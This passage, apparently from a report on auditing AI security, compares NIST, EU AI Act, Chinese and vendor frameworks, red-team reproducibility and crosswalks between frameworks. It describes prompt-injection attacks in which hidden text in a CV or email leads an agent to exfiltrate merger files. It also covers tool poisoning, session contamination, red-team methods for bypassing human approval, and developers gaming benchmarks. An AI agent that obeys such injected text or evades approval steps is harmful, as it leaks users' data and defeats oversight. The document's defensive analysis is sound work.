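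In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596). The draft applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes many organisations already use for ordinary IT, to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first concerns the security of the AI system itself. One outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework is that an organisation keeps an inventory of its software, services and systems. An auditor can check this by finding an AI agent in use and looking for it in the inventory. The draft also gives outcomes a priority from 1 to 3, which helps an organisation decide where to start but doesn't define what counts as passing an audit.

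NIST's planned control overlays may be more useful to auditors. An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular kind of system, and an August 2025 concept paper proposed separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. NIST already publishes procedures for assessing the controls in SP 800-53, so auditors would have a way to check each requirement. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), also cites NIST's work on standards for AI agents as a reason for companies to expect more compliance demands. NIST is still developing those standards, so auditors can't yet use them as criteria.

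### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 is binding law, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include most recruitment software, such as the CV-scoring system in David C's example. Providers must ensure that their systems achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and are "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The article names several attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". It doesn't name prompt injection, but the hidden line in the CV is an attempt to alter the system's output.

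By the two-auditor test, Article 15 is a principle, even though breaking it can be expensive. The EU intends harmonised standards to supply the detail. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the law it covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. ETSI's EN 304 223 is not a substitute. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for it (EVS, 2025) lists no EU directive or regulation that it supports.

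As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety law already covered. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards were late. Auditors should take the dates from the Act's current consolidated text, since many older guides give only the original ones.

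Even when the duties apply, an outside auditor may never see the system. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Providers must also keep monitoring their systems after sale. TS 104 008 (ETSI, 2026), published in January, sets out a method for this that automates conformity checks and repeats them as a system changes. Repeating the checks keeps the findings current, but someone must first define each check precisely enough for a computer to run it.

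### China's numerical thresholds

China has gone furthest in setting numerical requirements. Its standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, contains basic security requirements for generative AI services. The standard is formally only recommended, but providers use it for the security assessment that Chinese regulators expect before a public launch.

To test a model's answers, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The standard also sets pass rates for samples of the training data.

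Most of these thresholds concern content. The tests are based on 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial and personal rights. Providers must also guard against malicious inputs such as injection attacks, but the standard sets no maximum success rate for them. A model could therefore pass every numerical test and still forward the merger files to an attacker.

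The numerical thresholds help an audit because two assessors with the same results must reach the same verdict. The assessors may still get different results, because providers build their own question banks and someone has to judge which answers are acceptable. Results also depend on which questions are sampled. A model that gives acceptable answers to 91% of a very large question bank will fall below 90% in about one in eight random samples of 1,000.

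### A line-by-line audit of three frameworks

Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, tried to measure the security gaps in government frameworks. They examined NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI written for the European Commission. The researchers acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards, but argue that organisations use them as security guides anyway.

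Five researchers read the documents line by line and recorded every recommendation or policy that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They agreed closely about which passages were a problem, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.90 (the measure corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders always agree). Four industry experts then reviewed a selection, mainly of the more serious concerns, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three experts accepted.

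Of the 136 concerns in the final list, 60 involved processes without enough detail to follow, 33 ambiguous wording, 31 weak protection of data, and 12 controls that nobody could enforce as written. The first two groups, about two-thirds of the total, involved text that was not specific enough. For example, different organisations could interpret NIST's phrase "acceptable limits" very differently.

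The ICO toolkit recommends consulting a data protection officer about whether processing is lawful. The researchers first considered this too vague to enforce, but after talking to the experts, they accepted that an organisation could document each consultation. An auditor could then check that the consultations took place, but couldn't tell from the records whether the advice was any good.

The study's metrics are much weaker than its reading of the texts. The researchers scored each concern by multiplying its probability, from 1 to 5, by its severity, from 1 to 4, and built four indices from these scores. The last two rows below show two of the indices.

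| | NIST framework | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 78 | 30 | 28 |
| Rated high or extremely high | 49 | 19 | 17 |
| Share rated high or extremely high | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| Reported "compliance-security gap" | 69% | 80% | 75% |
| Reported "attack vector potential" | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The paper describes the compliance-security gap as the share of high-risk concerns that a framework leaves unaddressed, but its formula divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns. The ICO toolkit's 80% gap therefore doesn't mean that it misses 80% of the risks, since the study never counted the risks that the toolkit handles well. The reported gaps also don't match the ratings elsewhere in the paper, which give almost the same share for all three frameworks. Different cut-offs for "high" may explain this, but then the ranking depends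 on the cut-off. The paper also later gives NIST's gap as 56%.

For each type of cause, the index of attack vector potential multiplies the share of concerns by the share of the total risk score, then adds up the products. It uses no information about attackers. The result is high when one cause dominates, as in ALTAI, where 19 of the 28 concerns were under-defined processes. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares, without using the risk scores, reproduces all three published values.

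A third index, the root cause vulnerability score, gives each cause's share of the total risk. The shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes. The paper reports an average of 0.25 for NIST and the ICO, which had four types of cause. ALTAI had no unenforceable controls, so it had only three types of cause and the worst reported average, 0.33.

The list of vague passages is still useful to anyone revising these frameworks, but the indices shouldn't guide a choice between them. The researchers largely agreed on which sentences were problematic, whereas a buyer needs to know whether two auditors would agree that a particular system meets a given criterion. Testing that would require giving several auditors the same system and criteria and comparing their verdicts.

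### Flexible principles or testable rules

Agencies have good reasons for writing principles rather than precise rules. A single text has to cover chatbots, fraud detectors and agents, owned by anyone from a small charity to a bank, and these need different safeguards. Attacks also change faster than standards. CAISI's red teamers showed that an agent that resists an old set of attacks can be easy to hijack with new ones, so such an agent could still meet a rule based on the old set. A precise rule also sets a minimum, which may discourage companies from doing more.

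Auditors and the people who rely on them have reasons to want firmer requirements. In a presentation on security rules for radio equipment, ETSI (2021) reported its cybersecurity committee's view that legal certainty requires tests with clear pass or fail results and no human judgement. Few of the requirements in ETSI's AI standard would meet that condition. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) argue in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* that assessors can interpret the same evidence differently, which makes results hard to defend when a buyer or regulator asks how the assessor reached them.

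In their alternative, an assessor inspects specified files, such as configurations and scan reports, and scores each control from 0 to 3 using a rubric. Fixed rules based on ATLAS then calculate how feasible each attack technique is. The researchers proved that, under these rules, a stronger control never makes an attack look easier. They also tried the method on five open-source projects. In one, setting a group of controls to the top score reduced the project's total from 324 to 266, but its most serious risk stayed the same because other controls were still missing.

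The proofs cover only the calculation. People assign the scores and decide which controls count against which techniques, so two teams that interpret the rubric differently may get different results, even though each result is reproducible. The method also bases feasibility levels on the recorded controls, without testing attacks on the system. It is therefore better for tracking one project over time than for helping a buyer estimate how often an attack would work.

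Agencies can use different approaches for different requirements. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for measurable standards that stay closely tied to changing threats. Rules about permissions, registries, logs and human approval can be strict, because the tests are repeatable. For a model's resistance to attack, a standard could fix the test procedure, including the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the method of judging success, while a separate body updates the attacks. The organisation would have to state its pass threshold before the test. Buyers could then see when two systems had passed against different thresholds, which a bare statement of conformity with EN 304 223 would not show.

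ETSI has done something similar for internet-connected consumer devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* describes a standard that lets manufacturers choose their security measures, with a separate specification for testing them. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security believes the specification makes test results comparable. This is an encouraging precedent for TS 104 216, but devices are an easier case because a flaw such as an easily guessed password is still there when the test is repeated.

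## What do security vendors' own frameworks add?

Companies that sell AI security products have published their own frameworks, partly because they need a name for each attack their products detect. In *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, Chang (2026) lists product development among the purposes of her team's frameworks. Google describes its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) as a public version of the one it uses internally. A framework can also help with sales. Cisco advertises that its AI Defense product aligns customers with NIST, ATLAS and OWASP through "a single integration".

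A framework with a commercial origin can still be useful. In 2020, Microsoft worked with MITRE and 11 other organisations on a matrix of attacks on machine learning that later became ATLAS, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

### Cisco's four levels

Cisco released its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework in December 2025. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) starts from 19 objectives, the attacker's reasons for attacking. Below these are 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, which describe the method in increasing detail. The lowest level, procedures, covers the exact tools and text of an attack. Cisco doesn't catalogue procedures because they are too numerous and change too fast.

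In the attack on the merger files, the hidden instructions would fall under the objective Goal Hijacking (OB-001), the technique Indirect Prompt Injection (AITech-1.2) and the subtechnique for obfuscated injections (AISubtech-1.2.2). Writing them in white on a white background is a procedure. The theft would fall under a separate subtechnique, Data Exfiltration via Agent Tooling (AISubtech-8.2.3).

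Security vendors' frameworks mainly give auditors more detail about how agents connect to tools and to each other, so developers can see from a finding what to repair. OWASP's agentic list has one entry for supply chains, while Cisco lists 22 supply chain threats and, separately, 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. In one of Cisco's examples, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate database tool, and agents then send their queries to the attacker.

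The hierarchy is less helpful for setting an audit's scope. Cisco suggests choosing the objectives that matter most to an organisation and testing the techniques under them, but each technique appears under only one objective. Detection Evasion is under Supply Chain Compromise, although Cisco acknowledges that it can serve nearly every other objective. An auditor who selected only Data Privacy Violations would therefore not test Detection Evasion.

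Some codes in Cisco's report also have two names. AITech-1.3 is Multi-Agent Prompt Injection in the body and Goal Manipulation in the appendix, and OB-005 is called both System Manipulation and Persistence. An audit report should therefore give the name as well as the code.

### The gaps Cisco claims to fill

"We just found the existing frameworks to be insufficient," Chang says in Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025). Her team's report rates the public frameworks like this:

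| Dimension | MITRE ATLAS | NIST taxonomy | OWASP | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Lifecycle scope | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Multi-agent/tools | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Multi-modal | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Unified integration | No | Partial | No | Yes |

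Cisco chose the dimensions, rated itself and published no rule for what counts as "partial". At least one rating, the "No" for ATLAS on agents and tools, looks wrong, because MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents two months earlier, including the one for stealing data through an agent's tools. Chang's slides from February 2026 repeat that "No" but also match one of Cisco's subtechniques to an ATLAS entry called LLM Plugin Compromise. Cisco may have meant that ATLAS doesn't cover several agents working together, but the row also includes tools. The "No" for OWASP on content safety is also too harsh, since the report's appendix calls that coverage "limited".

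ATLAS leaves out content safety, meaning the prevention of harmful or offensive output. This is a gap only if a security framework should cover content safety.

### Security and content safety in one list

Cisco argues for combining them because attackers often use a security weakness to obtain harmful content, for example by jailbreaking a model to make it write malware. Testers should therefore try each method of attack with each type of content. This is good advice for testing a public chatbot.

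The combination makes the classification awkward. Cisco puts 25 types of content under one objective, more than a fifth of its 112 subtechniques. These are kinds of output, such as profanity, animal abuse or unauthorised medical advice, whereas subtechniques elsewhere are ways of attacking. Many of these outputs can occur without an attacker, which creates the same difficulty for security auditors as OWASP's misinformation entry.

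It can also distort a score. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco test of 15 closed models, found that single prompts most often elicited hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A buyer of the agent that reads customers' mail would care much more about leaked orders than about swearing, and needs separate results for each. Conley and Chang themselves criticise existing benchmarks for focusing too much on content safety and too little on security.

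### From the framework to the product

Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* calls the framework "vendor-agnostic" and also announces its integration into AI Defense. These claims are compatible, since anyone can use the categories without buying AI Defense. Cisco has also released some of its scanners as open source. In an example from Chang's slides, one scanner finds a tool whose description contains a hidden request for the user's secret keys. The scanner labels this Tool Poisoning, rates it high and quotes the suspicious text, so a second auditor can check the evidence.

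Cisco's framework is less complete on what to do about a finding. Its lists for MCP and supply chains include mitigations, but Chang and colleagues say the first release doesn't fully match the objectives to controls. Chang, Anderson and colleagues have announced links between the framework and the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents.

### Google starts from the system, Microsoft from failures

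Google organized SAIF around the parts of an AI system rather than the attacker's aims. Its risk map divides a system into four components: data, infrastructure, model and application. The map shows where each of 15 risks occurs and which controls address it. The risks include Insecure Model Output, and the controls include Input/Output Validation. The controls give an auditor a starting list of safeguards to check, which Cisco's framework mostly doesn't yet provide.

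Google Cloud calls these controls "technology-agnostic" and offers guidance on implementing them with its own services, including Model Armor, which filters malicious inputs and sensitive outputs. A company could use a competitor's filter instead. In either case, the auditor should test the filter, because having one doesn't show that it stops attacks.

Microsoft's taxonomy covers only agents. For the first version, in April 2025, its red team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method of asking how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. The second version, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), draws on a year of attacks on deployed agents and adds seven failure modes. Some, such as goal hijacking, overlap with OWASP's agentic list. A more distinctive one is session context contamination, in which an attacker plants information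 early in a long session to bias the agent's later decisions, though no single step looks suspicious. In another, an attacker uses text too small for a person to notice to mislead an agent that operates a computer through its screen.

The most useful finding for auditors is that bypassing human approval was the failure Microsoft's red team exploited most consistently. The team wore users down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. One suggested repair for the email assistant was to make the user confirm each message, so an auditor should attack that confirmation step too. Microsoft recommends generating the approval request from the action itself, because a hijacked agent could describe the action misleadingly. An auditor could check whether the request shows the real recipient and attachments even when the agent calls the message a routine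 summary.

Microsoft rates the frequency of these failures only in words such as "high" and "very high", and doesn't say how many systems it tested. Readers can use the taxonomy's categories, but they can't estimate from these findings how likely their own agent is to fail. Microsoft calls the taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", so a supplier's claim to comply with it would mean little.

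### What "proprietary" can mean

A framework can be proprietary only in the sense that a company owns it and decides when to change it. Outsiders can still use Cisco's, Google's and Microsoft's categories, because all three companies publish them. A vendor may also keep private its test set (the attacks it runs) or its scoring (how it decides whether an attack succeeded and turns the results into a grade).

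Published categories are not enough to repeat a test, because a category such as "indirect prompt injection" covers countless possible emails, and some work far more often than others. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that anyone can download, sending each one 1,024 single prompts drawn at random from "a proprietary prompt database". Outsiders can't repeat the test because they can't obtain those prompts.

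They also ran multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers over a conversation. The report names the five strategies and identifies GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, as both attacker and judge, but it doesn't list the 96 malicious goals or the judge's instructions. The number of conversations is also unclear. Trying five strategies on 96 goals would take 480 conversations for one model and 3,840 for eight, but the report gives a total of 499 across all models.

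Conley and Chang's later test used 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Cisco's researchers chose the prompts, partly for their high success rates. The report labels results with Cisco's published categories, but it describes as "outside the scope" the procedure for judging success, including how much of it people did. The multi-turn success rates in the two Cisco reports aren't comparable, because the earlier report counted success per conversation and the later one counts it per attack, with nearly five attacks in an average conversation.

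To repeat a published result, an outsider would need both Cisco's prompts and its judging method. With only the prompts, they could rerun the attacks but would have to guess which answers Cisco would count as successes. The judging method alone would only let them check the verdicts on any transcripts Cisco shared, or apply the method to other attacks.

Cisco is more open about how it turns success rates into grades. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that its public leaderboard gives equal weight to resisting single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. A combined score of at least 85% is "Excellent", and 70% to 84% is "Good". The table applies this rule to two models from Conley and Chang's test and shows the result if multi-turn attacks counted for three-quarters of the score.

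| Model | Single prompts resisted | Multi-turn attacks resisted | Equal weights | Multi-turn counts for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 97% | 75% | 86%, Excellent | 81%, Good |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 66% | 92% | 79%, Good | 86%, Excellent |

The choice of weights determines which model ranks higher. A company running a chatbot might reasonably prefer the second weighting, because attackers can keep trying. It can recalculate the scores only because Cisco published the rule and the separate rates. A buyer who saw only the "Excellent" rating that equal weights produce wouldn't know that a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on GPT-5.4 had succeeded.

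### What OWASP tells buyers to ask

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published in February 2026, is a guide for organisations choosing a red-teaming company or tool. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the guide treats reproducibility as essential. It warns against scores if the vendor doesn't explain how it calculated severity or how to reproduce the results. It also advises buyers to ask for measurable quantities, such as the rate of unsafe tool calls, and human verification of the most serious findings.

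The guide also calls for logs that allow an exact replay of a multi-step attack. The German security-testing firm usd adds, in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), that vendors should document attack attempts and success rates. A client needs the failed attempts to calculate a success rate. Replay works less well for adaptive attacks, because each message responds to the model's previous answer. If the model answers differently the second time, the recorded messages may no longer make sense, so a failed replay doesn't prove that the weakness has gone.

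usd thinks that the guide gives automated tools too much prominence, though usd itself sells tests by human experts. It also objects to the guide's division of systems into simple and advanced, since even a simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions.

OWASP's advice partly encourages secrecy. Its guide treats it as a warning sign when a vendor presents stock jailbreaks as original work, and as a good sign when custom tests find something new. Vendors therefore benefit from having attacks that nobody else has. They can still meet the demand for reproducibility by giving the client full logs in confidence. But the hospital comparing two AI products isn't the client in either audit, so it would have to ask each supplier for the logs.

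### How far the case for secrecy goes

A developer who has the test prompts can train a model to refuse them without making it better at resisting others. Conley and Chang cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks that found test data leaking into training data and incentives to game the results. CAISI uses language models to search its test transcripts for cheating, but a transcript might not show that a developer had trained on the questions. This risk is a strong reason to keep at least some current attacks private.

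Attack libraries also take work to build, and publishing them gives that work to competitors. CalypsoAI, which runs another security leaderboard, renews its attacks every month, using a team of AI agents that review thousands of publications and forums for new ideas. But CalypsoAI says the agents work much faster than human red teams, so this reason for keeping attacks private may be weakening. Vendors could publish old attacks after replacing them and giving developers time to fix the weaknesses. Outsiders could then check past results without seeing the current test.

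These arguments are much weaker for scoring rules. A developer who knows that a leaderboard weights two rates equally still doesn't know which prompts to train against, and writing the rule down takes very little effort. Automated judges are a partial exception. If a judge counts every answer that begins with an apology as a refusal, a developer could train a model to apologise and then comply. But such a judge is already unreliable, and secrecy would hide the fault from buyers as well. A vendor could withhold the judge's exact instructions but publish its definition of success, its severity rules and how often its verdicts match people's.

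Commercial testers can publish their methods, as the testing laboratory SecureIQLab did with its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026). Chang and colleagues criticise AI developers for keeping much of their methodology proprietary, which they say makes results harder to reproduce and verify independently. By the same standard, Cisco should publish how it judges success, even if it keeps its prompts private.

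## Can a finding be translated from one framework into another?

A hospital choosing between two products may find that one supplier's audit report lists OWASP risks and the other's lists ATLAS techniques. It has to convert the findings before it can compare them. The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that links entries of one framework to entries of another. Many crosswalks list only the paired entries. NIST (2025), for example, linked its profile for generative AI to AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore. The table pairs NIST's action GV-1.3-002 with AI Verify's Safety 4.3.1 and Security 5.12.1. Readers have to work out whether an organisation that has done one of these has also done the others.

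### What a link can mean

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's method for making more informative links. An expert first writes down who will use the mapping, for what purpose, and what kinds of entry it will connect. The expert then chooses a style of relationship, maps a representative sample and asks other experts to review it, which reduces the effect of individual bias. In this method, a pair of entries listed without a description of their relationship means only that the two are related.

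One of the more informative styles, based on set theory, treats each entry as a set of contents, so one entry can be equal to another, a subset of it, a superset of it, overlap with it, or have no relationship to it. The expert also states whether the judgement is based on wording, meaning or practical result. This basis can change the answer. For example, one NIST framework covers credentials for "authorized devices, users and processes", and another has almost the same sentence with "individuals" instead of "users". The two entries overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

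The type of link determines what an auditor can carry over from entry A in one framework to entry B in another.

| Relationship | A finding under A | A clean result for all of A |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | Also counts under B | Also counts for B |
| A is narrower than B | Also counts under B | Covers only part of B |
| A is broader than B | May fall outside B | Also counts for B |
| A and B overlap | May fall outside B | Covers only part of B |
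| A and B are merely related | Unknown | Unknown |

Findings carry over from narrow entries to broad ones, and clean results carry over from broad entries to narrow ones. An agent that is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection is vulnerable to prompt injection. But an agent that resisted every indirect injection in a test may still follow malicious instructions that a user types. The hospital needs to compare both findings and clean results, and it can do so in full only when two entries are mapped as "equal".

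Converting a finding through a chain of links is riskier still. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, but if A only overlaps with B and B with C, A and C may have nothing in common. For example, Excessive Agency overlaps with Sensitive Information Disclosure, because an agent with too many permissions may leak files. Sensitive Information Disclosure overlaps with the extraction of training data, because a model may repeat personal details it learned in training. But a model with no permissions can also leak its training data, so extraction doesn't have to involve Excessive Agency. Somebody who converts a finding from OWASP to NIST and then from NIST to ATLAS can therefore end up with an entry unrelated to the original finding.

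Experts can add link types to large mappings. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, gives each of its links to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework a type and a strength score. It treats GOVERN 1.5, on reviewing risk management regularly, as a subset of its own control for a risk management programme, with a strength of 10. GOVERN 1.5 only overlaps with the catalogue's controls for risk assessments and risk registers, with a strength of 5. Readers must still work out which part two overlapping entries share, so Scarfone and colleagues recommend set relationships mainly for frameworks that are already similar.

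### OWASP's crosswalk

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act and standards from NIST and ISO. Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes an April version in more detail. That version covered 41 vulnerabilities: ten from the LLM list, ten from the agentic list and 21 data security risks.

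OWASP's description of the September crosswalk gives no link types. In the April version, every file listed the controls from a framework that address a given vulnerability, but "address" is a loose term. NIST's method has a separate style for links in which one entry helps to achieve another, and it distinguishes a necessary component from one option among several. For example, making the user confirm each message is one option for limiting what an email assistant can do, and removing its ability to send mail is another. A control could also "address" a vulnerability by making attacks only slightly harder, so a company can have every linked control and still have the vulnerability. For links to ATLAS techniques, "address" must mean something else, since a technique is something an attacker does.

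It is also unclear who checked the links. Guilherme Junior created the crosswalk and leads the work on it. A script checks each file's sections, links and counts, so it would catch a missing section but not an unsuitable control. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative*, which is responsible for the crosswalk, promises automated and peer-reviewed validation of contributed data, but doesn't identify who reviewed particular links or report how often reviewers agreed.

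Unsuitable links between frameworks can be common. *Cross-Framework Mapping*, from The Art of Service, a company that sells crosswalks, describes how the company withdrew 72 of them and re-examined all 23,003 underlying links. It rejected 12,944, or 56%. One requirement had a title that sounded like access control, so the company's automated process had linked it to access controls in eight frameworks, but it actually required notifying customers within 72 hours when someone accessed their data. All 72 crosswalks relied entirely on that process, so 56% is a poor guide to the error rate elsewhere, but the example shows why somebody has to read both entries in full.

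The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* proposes comparing a language model's links with those of experts, using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If the experts reach only 0.65 among themselves, it makes no sense to demand 0.90 from the model. This standard is sensible, but the suggested sample of 20 to 30 controls is small. With 30 yes-or-no judgements and a 50% chance of agreeing by luck, a measured kappa of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.92.

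The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has stricter rules for the links in its own risk map. Its *Framework Mappings Style Guide* requires contributors to be able to defend each link in one sentence and advises them to think again if one entry has more than four links to the same framework. If nothing fits well, they leave the mapping empty. CoSAI keeps the reasons for the links out of the published data, so users see only identifiers. It also warns that no framework's maintainers have reviewed or approved the links.

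A weak link between frameworks does more damage when it is used to calculate a score. The April version of OWASP's crosswalk came with a web app where a company selects the frameworks it implements and sees its coverage. The app labels a score "tool-validated" once evidence, such as results from an attack tool, supports at least 20 vulnerabilities. The list has 41, so a company could earn that label with no evidence for more than half of them.

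### Attacks without a counterpart

A crosswalk can't translate a finding into a framework that has no entry for it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) sorted attacks into 11 types by technical method and matched them to the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS. Neither framework had an entry for adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further to remove its safeguards. The NIST taxonomy also had no entry for code injection, such as malicious code hidden in a model file.

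ATLAS lacked four more of their attacks:

- attribute inference, which reveals an unknown fact about a person in the training data
- property inference, which reveals a fact about the training data as a whole
- prompt stealing, which reconstructs a prompt from the output it produced
- Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells

MITRE has updated ATLAS since then and may have filled some of these gaps. Where a gap remains, an auditor translating a report has to leave the finding out or file it under the nearest entry. CoSAI's rule favours leaving it out. That is right for a risk map but dangerous in an audit report, because a reader could conclude that the system doesn't have the weakness.

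*Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compared OWASP and ATLAS using attacks instead of definitions, coding 52 ATLAS case studies against the categories of OWASP's LLM list. It found "substantial but uneven alignment", with three kinds of gap: some OWASP categories rarely came up in ATLAS, some vulnerabilities were specific to one type of data, such as images, and OWASP had no category for the attacker's preparations.

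The earlier example of the stolen merger files also shows the last gap. ATLAS has a technique for writing the malicious instructions, but no OWASP risk corresponds to it, because the company has done nothing wrong when the attacker writes them. The first gap is harder to interpret. A category may be rare in ATLAS because attackers seldom exploit it, because victims don't report the attacks, or because the category mostly covers failures that don't involve an attacker.

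### One attack, five percentages

Suppose an auditor tests the email assistant with only the merger-file attack, then reports the share of each framework that the test touched. The table uses the OWASP and ATLAS entries from the earlier example, the two Cisco subtechniques that describe the same attack, and Kiribuchi and colleagues' single category for prompt injection. It counts each ATLAS sub-technique as its parent technique.

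| Framework | Entries touched | Entries in total | "Coverage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| OWASP agentic list | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| ATLAS, November 2025 | 4 | 84 | 5% |
| Cisco subtechniques | 2 | 112 | 2% |

The auditor sent the same email to the same assistant in every row, so the percentage mostly depends on how finely each framework divides the subject. Even 30% overstates how much a single email covers. A supplier can advertise broader coverage by choosing a framework with a shorter list.

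The number of findings varies just as much between frameworks, which makes it an unreliable measure of progress. Suppose the company makes the assistant ask for confirmation before it sends anything, and the confirmation works. Under OWASP, this fixes two of three findings (67%), because the assistant can no longer send files without approval and the outsider no longer receives them. Under ATLAS, it blocks one of four steps (25%). An auditor who had recorded only NIST's class for indirect prompt injection would again report no change.

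### There and back

Translating a finding into another framework and back shows what gets lost. An auditor could file all three OWASP findings under NIST's Indirect Prompt Injection, since they all come from one attack. The closest OWASP entry to that class is LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection, so translating back leaves one finding instead of three. The lost findings include the easiest problem to fix, the assistant's ability to send files without approval. Adding NIST's class for compromised connected resources would record that the attacker reached the files and the mail tool, but not whether the assistant had asked the user first.

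Following every link causes the opposite problem. Kiribuchi and colleagues match prompt injection to four ATLAS techniques, and the earlier description of the merger-file attack also used four.

| ATLAS techniques in the attack | ATLAS techniques reached through the link |
|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Crafting | LLM Jailbreak |
| LLM Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection |
| Data from AI Services | Extract LLM System Prompt |
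| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | RAG Poisoning |

Only one technique is in both columns. The attacker didn't need to extract the system prompt or poison the document store that a model searches (RAG poisoning), yet an automatic translation would list both. It would also omit the theft, partly because MITRE added the exfiltration technique later. The researchers' match is still a reasonable list of techniques that prompt injections can involve, but an auditor needs the test evidence to know which ones this attack used.

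Translating a finding into another framework and back is also ambiguous when several entries in the first framework map to one entry in the second. Kiribuchi and colleagues match attribute inference, model inversion and data reconstruction to a single NIST class, Reconstruction. A reader given only that class cannot tell which of the three attacks the auditor carried out.

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, proposes a common taxonomy with nine domains and 53 sub-threats. He classified all 133 incidents he reviewed from the AI Incident Database. That is weaker evidence for the taxonomy than it sounds, because any incident can be classified if the categories are broad enough, and his broad Misuse domain alone took 61% of the incidents. The merger-file attack would still fit several of his sub-threats, including Prompt Injection,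 Sensitive Data Leakage and Data Exfiltration, which are in three different domains. His taxonomy is also one more to translate, unless it replaces all the others.

### When the numbers change

New editions can break links that were once correct. In the April version of OWASP's crosswalk, Guilherme Junior links the reconnaissance stage of LAAF, a red-teaming framework, to LLM07 without giving a year. He was using the 2025 list, where LLM07 is System Prompt Leakage, which fits an attacker gathering information. In the 2026 list, LLM07 is Misinformation, which has little to do with reconnaissance. A link to any of the eight risks that changed rank breaks in the same way.

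CoSAI asks contributors to include the year to prevent this misreading, but somebody still has to update the link. System Prompt Leakage has become Hidden Context Exposure, LLM08:2026, which is broader because it also covers hidden tool descriptions. An old finding therefore carries over to the new entry, but an old clean result doesn't, since the auditor may never have tried to extract the tool descriptions. Set relationships work well for recording these changes, and Scarfone and colleagues give comparing two versions of a standard as a typical use. OWASP could publish a table of these relationships with each new edition.

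### Finding gaps and reusing evidence

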